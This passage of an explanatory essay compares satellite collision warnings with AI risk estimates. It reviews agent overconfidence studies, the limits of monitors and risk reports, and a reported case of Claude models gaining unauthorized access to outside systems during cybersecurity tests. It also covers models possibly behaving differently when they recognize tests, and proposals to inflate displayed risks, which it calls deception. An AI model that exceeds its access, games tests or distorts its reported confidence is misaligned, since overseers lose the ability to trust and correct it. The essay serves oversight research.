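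A range is most useful if people notice how wide it is, but the evidence that they do is mixed. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range for unemployment, people did not see the number as more or less uncertain, possibly because they did not know what counts as a wide range for it. In the climate study, by contrast, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. Budescu (2016) therefore advised the IPCC to let authors narrow the standard range for a term when the data allow it, for example by writing "Likely (65%–75%)".

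None of these experiments asked people to make a decision, so their results about unemployment figures can't show how an operator would act on a caveat about collision risk. A caveat that lowers her trust may be useful, because she should trust a Pc less when it is based on poor tracking. But the "diluted" flag in a conjunction message is a vague verbal caveat that could lead her to request more tracking, maneuver unnecessarily or dismiss the warning.

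### How far this applies to trained operators

LeClerc's students averaged about 19 years old, and most people in the other experiments were volunteers, pedestrians or members of online panels. Education alone may not make much difference, since Joslyn (2021) reports in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* that the benefits of numerical forecasts do not depend on higher education or special abilities. Professional training doesn't always prevent mistakes either. A scientist at the Dutch weather service told Gigerenzer and colleagues that when the service asked people, including meteorologists, what a chance of rain meant, the confusion was "striking".

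The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to satellite operators. Apart from the IPCC's definitions, the smallest probability in any of these experiments was 2.5 percent, which is 250 times a maneuver threshold of 1 in 10,000. They also have written procedures and colleagues who check their work, and a fixed threshold leaves less room for personal feelings about small numbers. Misreadings are more likely to matter where the procedure leaves operators a choice, such as whether to ask for more tracking or how long to wait.

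Training can easily teach an operator what a Pc refers to. The effect of experience is harder to correct, because real collisions are too rare to learn from. Operators have to rely on stated numbers instead, and Hertwig and colleagues cite a study in which doctors used base rates well when they had learned them from their own patients, but not when they had received them as numbers.

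## What stands behind an AI system's risk estimate

A satellite operator can look up the two orbits, their covariance matrices and the combined radius behind a Pc, but a person overseeing an AI system usually has much less to look up. The number she sees may be the system's own stated confidence, a score from a classifier or monitor that checks the system's behavior, or a judgment by the developer or an outside evaluator about how dangerous the whole system is.

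### Asking the system

The simplest way to get a risk estimate from an AI system is to ask it for one. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compared small and large language models on command-line tasks, gave each model the instructions for a task and asked for the probability that it would succeed, as a number between 0 and 1. Each estimate was the average of five answers. The models could not look at any files or try anything before answering.

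Everything else behind the answer comes from the model's training. A language model writes "0.8" the way it writes any other text, and the number doesn't show how much relevant data it rests on. The spread of the five answers is a poor substitute for a covariance matrix, because a model can give the same wrong answer five times.

Researchers measure calibration by having the model attempt the tasks and comparing its estimates with the results. In *Blind Spots*, each model attempted every task several times. Attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, so treating each one as independent evidence would have made the results look more certain than they were. The researchers therefore calculated margins of error by resampling whole tasks.

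### Two ways to score the estimates

Suppose an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, attempts ten tasks. It estimates a 90 percent chance of success on five of them and succeeds at three. It estimates a 50 percent chance on the other five and succeeds at two.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

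Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)².

Each 90 percent forecast of success adds 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Each 50 percent forecast adds 0.25 either way. The total over the 10 tasks is 2.9, so the Brier score is 0.29, where 0 is perfect.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. An analyst groups similar estimates, finds the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Here the gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.20.

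| Estimates for the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% (the agent's own) | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 60% and 40% (corrected) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The agent would have done better by estimating 50 percent every time. Correcting its estimates removes the calibration error, but their Brier score is then only slightly better than that of a constant guess, because the agent can barely tell the two groups apart.

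Neither score is much use for rare events. In the earlier example of 100,000 conjunctions, the forecaster who knew only the base rate and the forecaster who also had tracking data both have an ECE of zero. The tracking data lower the Brier score by less than 1 percent, from 0.0001000 to 0.0000991, even though they cut the operator's costs by 88 percent. A monitor for rare, serious behavior could therefore have an excellent Brier score and be nearly worthless.

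### How well agents predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three of the strongest models at the time on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent wrote a patch, a second agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked. Other agents gave estimates before the work started, and a third group inspected finished patches with instructions to look for bugs.

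The last three columns of this table measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate for finished patches | Before starting | Finished patch | Looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
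| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The GPT agents estimated a 27 percent chance of failure on average, but the actual chance was 65 percent. An overseer who accepted that estimate would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 2.4. According to Kaddour and colleagues, Barkan and colleagues also found in 2025 that every model they tested on coding tasks was overconfident.

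All three models were slightly better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail before starting than when they had a finished patch to inspect. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer, but with only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Estimates made during the work were no more informative. The Claude agents' average estimate of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, and it fell about as much on tasks they went on to solve as on tasks they failed.

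Overconfidence is easy to correct if someone has a record of past results. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve mapping the GPT agents' estimates to actual success rates, the ECE dropped from 0.42 to 0.01. But this correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. Discrimination was only 0.58, so the corrected estimates would mostly lie near 35 percent, much like those of the forecaster who knew only the base rate.

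### When the questions change

A correction also may not hold for tasks unlike those that supplied the data. If the tasks became harder and the success rate fell from 35 to 20 percent, estimates that still averaged 35 percent would be about 15 points too high. Unless the agent noticed that the tasks were harder and adjusted, nobody would see the error until enough new results came in.

The wording of the question also affects the estimate. Telling the GPT agents to look for bugs lowered their estimates by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed. The patches were the same, so the lower estimates reflected a change in tone, not new information. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, as an overseer would want, though neither difference was statistically significant. Pc, by contrast, does not depend on how an operator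 phrases her request.

Researchers can also train a model to state better estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded an agent when its stated confidence matched the eventual outcome. In two text-based environments, the agent got better at recognizing early on which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at the tasks. In a third, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded so rarely that the researchers could not tell whether the training had helped. The clearest gains were in distinguishing tasks the agent would fail from tasks it would complete, so an overseer whose agent usually handles a certain task well would learn little from its confidence about which attempt will fail.

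All of these studies concern task success, which is common enough to count. An agent can complete a task and still cause harm while doing it, so data on success rates can't show how well it estimates the risk of harm.

### Scores from classifiers and monitors

Developers often have a separate program watch an AI agent for harmful behavior. It may be a classifier, like the one that blocks dangerous commands in Claude Code, or a language model that reads a record of the agent's actions and rates how suspicious they look. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor and give it the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that visible reasoning has become a less complete source of evidence about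 what AI systems are doing.

A monitor's score of 0.8 may not mean an 80 percent chance of a problem. To check, a developer takes cases that people have labeled harmful or harmless and calculates what share of those scoring near 0.8 are harmful. That share depends on how common harmful cases are in the test. Suppose half the test cases are harmful, as are 80 percent of those scoring near 0.8. A score of 0.8 then raises the odds of harm fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1. In real use, perhaps 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, and the same fourfold increase gives odds of 4:9,999, or a chance of about 1 in 2,500. The score would then overstate the risk about 2,000-fold, even if the monitor was perfectly calibrated in the test.

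Labels are also scarce for low-scoring cases, where they are most needed to find missed harms. If people review only high-scoring cases, they learn how many were false alarms but not how many harmful cases scored low. They can check a random sample of low-scoring cases, but if all 1,000 cases in a sample are harmless, the 3/n rule shows only that the rate of harmful cases is probably below 0.3 percent. That would still allow up to 3,000 harmful cases among a million unflagged ones. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood".

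### Judgments about a whole system

People make the broadest estimates by weighing many kinds of evidence, and they usually state the result in words. For example, an early report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions.

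Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the same question about misalignment, meaning goals or behavior that the developer did not intend, into eight claims. One is that severe, undiscovered misalignment that shows up in most situations is "very unlikely". The four arguments for this claim draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of those models. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

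Whether four such arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If someone starts with even odds and each argument alone would cut the odds to a third, four independent arguments would leave odds of 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1.2 percent. But if a single mistake could undermine all four, together they might lower the odds no more than one would, leaving a probability of 25 percent. Nobody has drawn up anything like a covariance matrix to show how the arguments in a risk report depend on one another.

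Outside evaluators add evidence of their own. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, it drew on the developer's documents, non-public material from Anthropic, external research and its own measurements. METR (2026) lists these sources but uses no formula to turn them into a verdict, so another evaluator could reach a different verdict from the same sources.

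Nobody can measure the calibration of such judgments in the ordinary way, by comparing them with outcomes. If "low" meant a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, there would be an 82 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe across 20 "low" ratings. If it meant 5 percent, that chance would still be 36 percent. Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She also points out that good results on alignment benchmarks may mean only that the models were trained to do well on them. She wants evaluators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions so that other scientists can judge it.

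### A low estimate from weak evidence

Probability dilution lowers Pc when tracking is poor. The nearest counterpart in AI is a low estimate that results from tests or monitoring that could not have revealed much. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and the developer's tests find nothing. If q is the initial probability and d is the chance that the tests would have found the flaw, the probability after a clean result is

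q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

| Chance that the tests would find the flaw | Result | Probability of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Nothing found | 0.1% |
| 90% | Nothing found | 1.1% |
| 50% | Nothing found | 5.3% |
| 10% | Nothing found | 9.1% |

With dilution, an analyst who does everything right still computes a lower Pc when the data are very poor. Here, the correct probability stays close to 10 percent when the tests are poor, and the estimate comes out too low only if someone overestimates d. That is an easy mistake because d is rarely known and the result "nothing found" is the same in every row.

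Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, used a staff survey as evidence that the company's models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey was small enough for a single answer to matter, and METR thought its results were only weak evidence about the overall risk. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating of "very low". It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence is good evidence only if someone would have noticed and reported such automation.

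The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" that month. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

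The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review is therefore a careful reading of the company's own evidence, not an independent measurement of the risk.

METR's agreement rests on two different kinds of evidence. Limited capability is a positive reason to expect safety, like good tracking data showing that debris will pass far away. The evidence about the models' intentions is more like a diluted Pc, since the tests might have come out much the same if the models had been misaligned. That weakness mattered little in July but could matter much more later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and a 1 to 50 percent chance of trying, and that safeguards would fail half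 the time. Multiplying these gives a risk between 0.005 and 0.25 percent. If a later model has a 50 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the same ignorance about its intentions gives a range from 0.25 to 12.5 percent.

METR had used a similar argument a year earlier, when it agreed that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited (METR, 2025). It also thought that Anthropic's evaluations could have missed some misaligned reasoning. Models have since become far more capable, and their limits harder to measure. The commentary on the August report notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research are saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to show further progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published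 in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but its readers did not. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

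### What a search covers

A low incident count can depend on where people looked. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each session, but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set in August while collecting material for METR, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

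Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This larger search is much better evidence than the first, and finding all four known cases again was a useful check. But four cases are too few to measure how much a search misses. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16. The search also provides no evidence about incidents that did not involve the internet.

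### Where the comparison with orbits breaks down

Satellite analysts can use a physical model to estimate how Pc might change with better tracking. There is no equation for how much an AI system's risk estimate would change if the system were tested twice as thoroughly. METR can say that Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, but it can't calculate a maximum risk to report alongside the rating of "low", as satellite analysts can with maximum Pc.

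The Bayesian defense of a diluted Pc is also harder to make for AI. A satellite is so small that badly tracked debris is still unlikely to hit it. Not knowing a model's goals gives no similar reason to think misalignment is unlikely, so anyone who starts with a low probability has to argue for it, and others may start with a much higher one.

The same error can also affect an AI system's estimates in many cases. A geomagnetic storm can similarly throw off estimates of many orbits at once, but it passes within days. Every copy of a model has the same flaws until the developer changes it, and different models can have flaws in common. Before starting on the programming tasks, the three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues agreed 87 percent of the time on whether a task would succeed. Only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct, so an overseer who took the models' agreement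 as confirmation would usually have been wrong.

Shared errors make a large number of cases less informative than it looks. If the outcomes of n cases have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information about the overall rate as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 cases are worth about 10. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests that the same outside partner had built, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet while their instructions described a simulation. Thousands of sessions with correctly configured tests would have revealed little about that danger.

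Unlike debris, an AI system can also take part in estimating its own risk. Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude models for Anthropic, and the August risk report includes a section with Claude's review of the risk assessment. Self-review does not necessarily make the results too favorable. In the programming study, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The more basic problem is that a reviewer built on the same model may share the blind spot that caused a mistake. An AI system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, whereas debris does not change course when a radar tracks it. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

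AI developers have one advantage over satellite analysts, who can't send the same satellite past the same piece of debris a thousand times to see how often they collide. A developer can run an AI system on the same task as often as it likes and plant dangerous cases to measure how many a monitor catches. For Claude Code's classifier, 1,053 planted commands were enough to estimate the detection rate to within about two percentage points, at least for commands like those in the test.

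## How an AI system should word and display a warning

Researchers have tested several ways of displaying an AI system's uncertainty, mostly on paid online participants who answered questions or classified pictures. Mistakes in these tasks are common and harmless, so the results apply only loosely to warnings about rare, serious mistakes.

### What a confidence score changes

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020). After making a prediction, each person could switch to the model's. Some also saw the model's confidence score, worded as "correct N times out of 10" for similar individuals. People were right 65 percent of the time on their own, compared with 75 percent for the model.

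People who saw the model's confidence score switched to its answer more often when the score was high, while the others switched at about the same rate whatever the model's confidence. The pattern held even among people who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. But the score did not make final predictions more accurate, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. A low score therefore led people to rely on their own judgment where it was weakest. An overseer can use a low score only if she has better evidence than her own judgment, such as a test she can run or a log the AI system can't access.

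Studies from 2026 are also discouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who used a language model to answer difficult medical questions got 66 percent right when they saw no information about its uncertainty. When they saw that information, at three levels of detail, they got between 62 and 65 percent right, which was not a significant difference. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but the quality of its explanation mattered a good deal. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they observed than on its stated confidence. This is a problem for warnings about rare events, because nearly all of them will look wrong.

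### Words that express doubt

Language models usually express uncertainty in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw an AI system's answers, only half of which were correct.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without any doubt | 81% | 64% |
| Half of the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% |
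| Half began with words like "There is uncertainty, but" | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

The first-person wording significantly improved people's accuracy, but the experimenters had chosen at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. The wording helped because people had been trusting an inaccurate AI too much, and it raised their accuracy only to about that of people with no AI. With a more accurate AI, the same wording could do harm. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes another experiment in which such wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

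Small differences in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 68 percent of answers that began "I'm fairly sure it's" but 52 percent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's". They relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the probabilities the models had assigned to those answers internally. The 301 participants read the explanations that three models gave for their answers, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. On the measure of discrimination used earlier for coding agents, where guessing scores 0.5, the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 and people's estimates only about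 0.59 to 0.60.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that in cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. People's own answers were still no more accurate, probably because most knew too little about the topics to improve on the model.

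Explaining the uncertainty doesn't seem to help much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that adding an explanation changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read about specific risks of using language models for health questions were generally less comfortable relying on them, compared with a web search, than people who read a generic disclaimer. But explaining the mechanism behind the risks had no significant effect on trust.

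### Sets of possible answers

An AI system can also give a set of answers that should contain the right one at a stated rate, such as 95 percent of the time. The usual method is called conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that such a set doesn't show which answers are more credible, so it is unclear how a rational person should use it.

Sets are a poor way to warn of rare harm. If 1 command in 200 is harmful, a system that always gives the set "harmless" is right 99.5 percent of the time, so it meets a 95 percent target without giving a single warning. Sets are more useful for showing which possibilities the system can't rule out. If an agent can't tell whether it is connected to the live database or a test copy, listing both shows the overseer what to check.

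### Fitting the number to the reader

Even when a monitor's probabilities are calibrated, a user who combines them with her own judgment can make bad decisions. Suppose a monitor gives each of 200 commands a 5 percent chance of being harmful, and 10 of them are. The user is uneasy about half of the commands, but only 2 of the harmful ones are in that half. If she checks only the commands that make her uneasy, she will miss the other 8.

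*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proposes refitting the probabilities separately for each level of the user's confidence. In this example, the monitor would first ask for her opinion, then display 2 percent for the commands that make her uneasy and 8 percent for the others. Both numbers are calibrated, and they are more informative than displaying 5 percent for every command.

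Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with a card game and 703 people. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's calibrated probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well players' confidence aligned with the AI's by controlling which cards the players saw. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

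Most of that gain came from changing what the players saw, which a developer usually can't do. A developer can refit the AI's probabilities, but refitting gained only about 2 points and took data from 302 players. An overseer's judgments about rare harms would supply far less data.

A good fit may matter more over time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows mathematically that it makes learning from experience easier. If a user distinguishes four levels of her own confidence and the AI displays 100 levels, she may have to learn the best decision for each of 400 combinations. With a perfect fit, she only has to learn one cutoff for each of her four levels. The proof assumes that she always finds out what the other choice would have led to, but an overseer who blocks a command usually doesn't find out what it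 would have done.

### Distorting the number on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) deliberately displayed uncalibrated probabilities in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. People judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. They then saw advice with a confidence level and could revise their answers. About half the time, they ignored the advice entirely.

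Vodrahalli and colleagues used data on this behavior to find a better display. If p is the real confidence in the recommended answer, the display shows

1 / (1 + exp(−αA − β)), where A = ln[p/(1 − p)].

With α at 1 and β at 0, the display shows the original probability unchanged. With both at 1, it shows 55 percent as 77 percent and 90 percent as 96 percent. An exaggerated display of this kind increased people's final accuracy. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks with people in the UK, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher than with the unchanged display.

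The advice in these tasks was 5 to 26 points more accurate than the participants were, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. But most warnings about rare harm are false alarms, and exaggeration would make people respond to more of those too. Participants also got no feedback during the experiment, so they had no chance to notice the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

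An AI that understates its confidence can also improve people's calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, practiced with an AI that was right 94 percent of the time, and then worked without it. They were right about 70 percent of the time but were often almost certain of their answers. Calibration error fell from 0.063 to about 0.041 (0 is perfect) among those who had seen the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. It did not improve among those who had seen correct probabilities or plain yes-or-no answers. The first group had learned to be less certain in general but had not learned which cells were difficult.

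In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) studied 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who decided on loans. Calibrating the model barely changed what people did. Their decisions followed its predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated probabilities to offset the distortion in how people perceive them, as described by prospect theory. The study didn't measure whether the decisions were better.

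This correction would be dangerous in a warning. It lowers small probabilities on the assumption that people overestimate them, and the formula that Nizri and colleagues used would turn a risk of 1 percent into about 0.16 percent. But the experiments with gambles showed that people who have lived through many harmless outcomes tend to underweight rare events, so an experienced overseer would further discount a number that was already too low.

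### Whether good results could justify it

The case for distorting the displayed risk is that an accurate number doesn't guarantee an accurate belief. If overseers treat a risk of 5 in 1,000 as zero, displaying it as 20 in 1,000 might leave them closer to the truth and prevent harm. Anyone who judges a warning by its results should want the number that leads to the best decisions.

The effect of displaying risks at four times their real value depends on the overseer. One who rightly allows any action with a risk below 10 in 1,000 would block an action with a real risk of 5 in 1,000 because the display showed 20. Another, who had worked out that the numbers were four times too high, would divide them by four and be no better off than with an accurate display. She might also divide the next system's accurate numbers by four. And nobody could use the displayed numbers to check the system's calibration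 unless the system also kept the real ones.

People can also lose trust in a system they catch exaggerating. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who were helped to recognize that an AI's confidence was wrong rated their trust in its confidence scores at 4.2 to 4.3 on average instead of 4.9. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that people bet less on an AI's answers after seeing it make confident mistakes, and that they got worse results with it even after its confidence became accurate again.

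An AI that overstates its confidence can make people less willing to take its advice. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves tends to move toward the AI's stated confidence. As a result, many became overconfident and adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions.

Widely used probabilities are sometimes biased. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Overall, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, and probabilities below 30 percent were not well calibrated. Most warnings about serious harm would also have low probabilities, and readers are least likely to notice errors in these from experience.

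There is also an ethical objection to secretly inflating a risk. It fits the definition of deception in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which is an attempt to make someone form a false belief. It also takes a decision away from the person responsible for it. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) similarly objects to deceptive styles of advice, even if they improve accuracy on average, and suggests telling users which style the system is using. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* also rejects covert misreporting, despite its own results, and says the accurate probability should remain available.

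An AI system can influence an overseer openly, without exaggerating the probability. It can recommend an action, explain the consequences of a mistake, or warn at a lower probability. In LeClerc's road-salting game, students who saw advice with the real probability did better than those who saw the advice alone. The argument that better outcomes justify exaggeration would be much stronger if an exaggerated probability worked better than the real one with a recommendation, but none of these experiments compared the two.

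### Graded alarms

A graded alarm signals several levels of likelihood instead of only "warning" or "no warning". Many AI monitors already produce a score, and a single cutoff discards most of the information in that score.

Take the earlier detector that gave 10,098 warnings in a million cases, of which 99 were right. Suppose its scores make it possible to divide those warnings into red and amber (the split is invented):

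| Level | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| Amber | 19 | 9,799 | 0.2% |
| No warning | 1 | 989,901 | 0.0001% |

An overseer with time to check 280 cases could check every red warning and find 80 harmful cases. If all the warnings looked alike, she would find about three. But she may come to read amber as "safe". An amber case is still about 20 times as likely to be harmful as an average case, and if she ignored them all, she would miss 19 of the 100 harmful cases.

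Each level should call for a different action, because two levels that lead to the same action only give the overseer another distinction to learn. If a check costs $10 and a harmful case costs $1,000, the threshold for checking is 1 in 100, so the overseer should check only red warnings. If a harmful case costs $100,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and the overseer should check amber warnings too.

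In the classic experiment, *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988), people did a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for a signal, and an automatic monitor used color or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. These graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people trusted graded alarms more than yes-or-no alarms, complied with them more and did better on both tasks. Access to the underlying data helped people judge both kinds of alarm, but with yes-or-no alarms, checking the data hurt their performance on the other task. Both studies used laboratory tasks with frequent alarms, so they don't show how people would treat an amber warning that is right 1 time in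 500.

### What each part of a warning is for

A full warning should include the information an overseer needs to make a decision. Only some of these recommendations have experimental support, and most of that evidence comes from other fields.

| Part of the warning | What to write | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Event and time span | The specific harm, and when it could happen | Inferred from how people misread a "30 percent chance of rain" |
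| Probability | A count of similar cases, such as 5 in 1,000 | Numbers helped in weather decisions, but counts did no better than percentages |
| Base rate | The usual rate, out of the same total | Inferred |
| Evidence quality | What data the estimate rests on, with a range if possible | Tests show effects on trust, not on decisions |
| Useful check | What would change the estimate, and by how much | Inferred from the value of information |
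| Recommended action | One action, next to the probability | Tested in the road-salting game |
| Costs | The cost of acting and of being wrong | Inferred from students who rarely compared the two |
| Deadline | The last time to decide, and what happens without an answer | Inferred from satellite operations |

Suppose an agent is about to delete an old column of addresses from a company's production database, the live one that customers use. It has already copied the addresses to a new table and saved a backup of the whole database. It has also rehearsed the change on a separate copy. The warning might read as follows (all the figures are invented):

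> The recommended choice is to approve now. The agent is about to delete the old address column from the live customer database. In about 5 of 1,000 such changes, some addresses disappear within an hour. The rate for all database changes last year was 1 in 1,000. The evidence is good, because this change passed a rehearsal on last night's full copy, and of 2,000 similar changes that passed, 10 lost data. The true rate is probably between 2 and 9 in 1,000. No further checks are worth making, since a second rehearsal would find only about 1 in 50 of the remaining faults. If addresses do disappear, restoring the backup would take the store offline for three hours and cost about $100,000. Waiting until Sunday night would reduce the cost of an outage to about $10,000, but the delay would cost about $2,000. The agent will not make the change unless it receives an answer by 4:00 p.m.

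The expected loss from going ahead is 0.005 × $100,000 = $500. Waiting until Sunday would reduce it to $50, but a saving of $450 doesn't justify a delay that costs $2,000.

Now suppose the agent has not rehearsed the change, because it doesn't have permission to copy customer records. Its estimate happens to be the same:

> The agent recommends a rehearsal before it deletes the old address column from the live customer database. The risk that some addresses disappear within an hour is about 5 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for all database changes last year. The evidence for this estimate is poor, because the agent made it without rehearsing the change and has no record of similar ones. If addresses do disappear, restoring the backup would take the store offline for three hours and cost about $100,000. A rehearsal would take 30 minutes, cost about $50, and should catch about four in five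 faults. If it finds none, the risk falls to about 1 in 1,000. You need to start the rehearsal, because the agent cannot copy customer records. If you don't answer by 4:00 p.m., the agent will not make the change.

The rehearsal would cut the expected loss from $500 to about $100, so it is well worth $50. In the first case, another rehearsal would save only about $10. An overseer who saw only "5 in 1,000" would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

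The second warning's recommendation depends on an estimate that nobody has compared with results, and careful wording can't fix that. Agents often overestimate their chances of success. If the real risk is 50 in 1,000, the rehearsal is worth ten times as much, so the recommendation holds. If the risk is below about 0.6 in 1,000, the rehearsal costs more than it saves, but the company wastes at most $50.

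### When to interrupt, batch or act automatically

Nobody should have to read a warning like these about every command. An interruption is worthwhile if

p > C/(kL),

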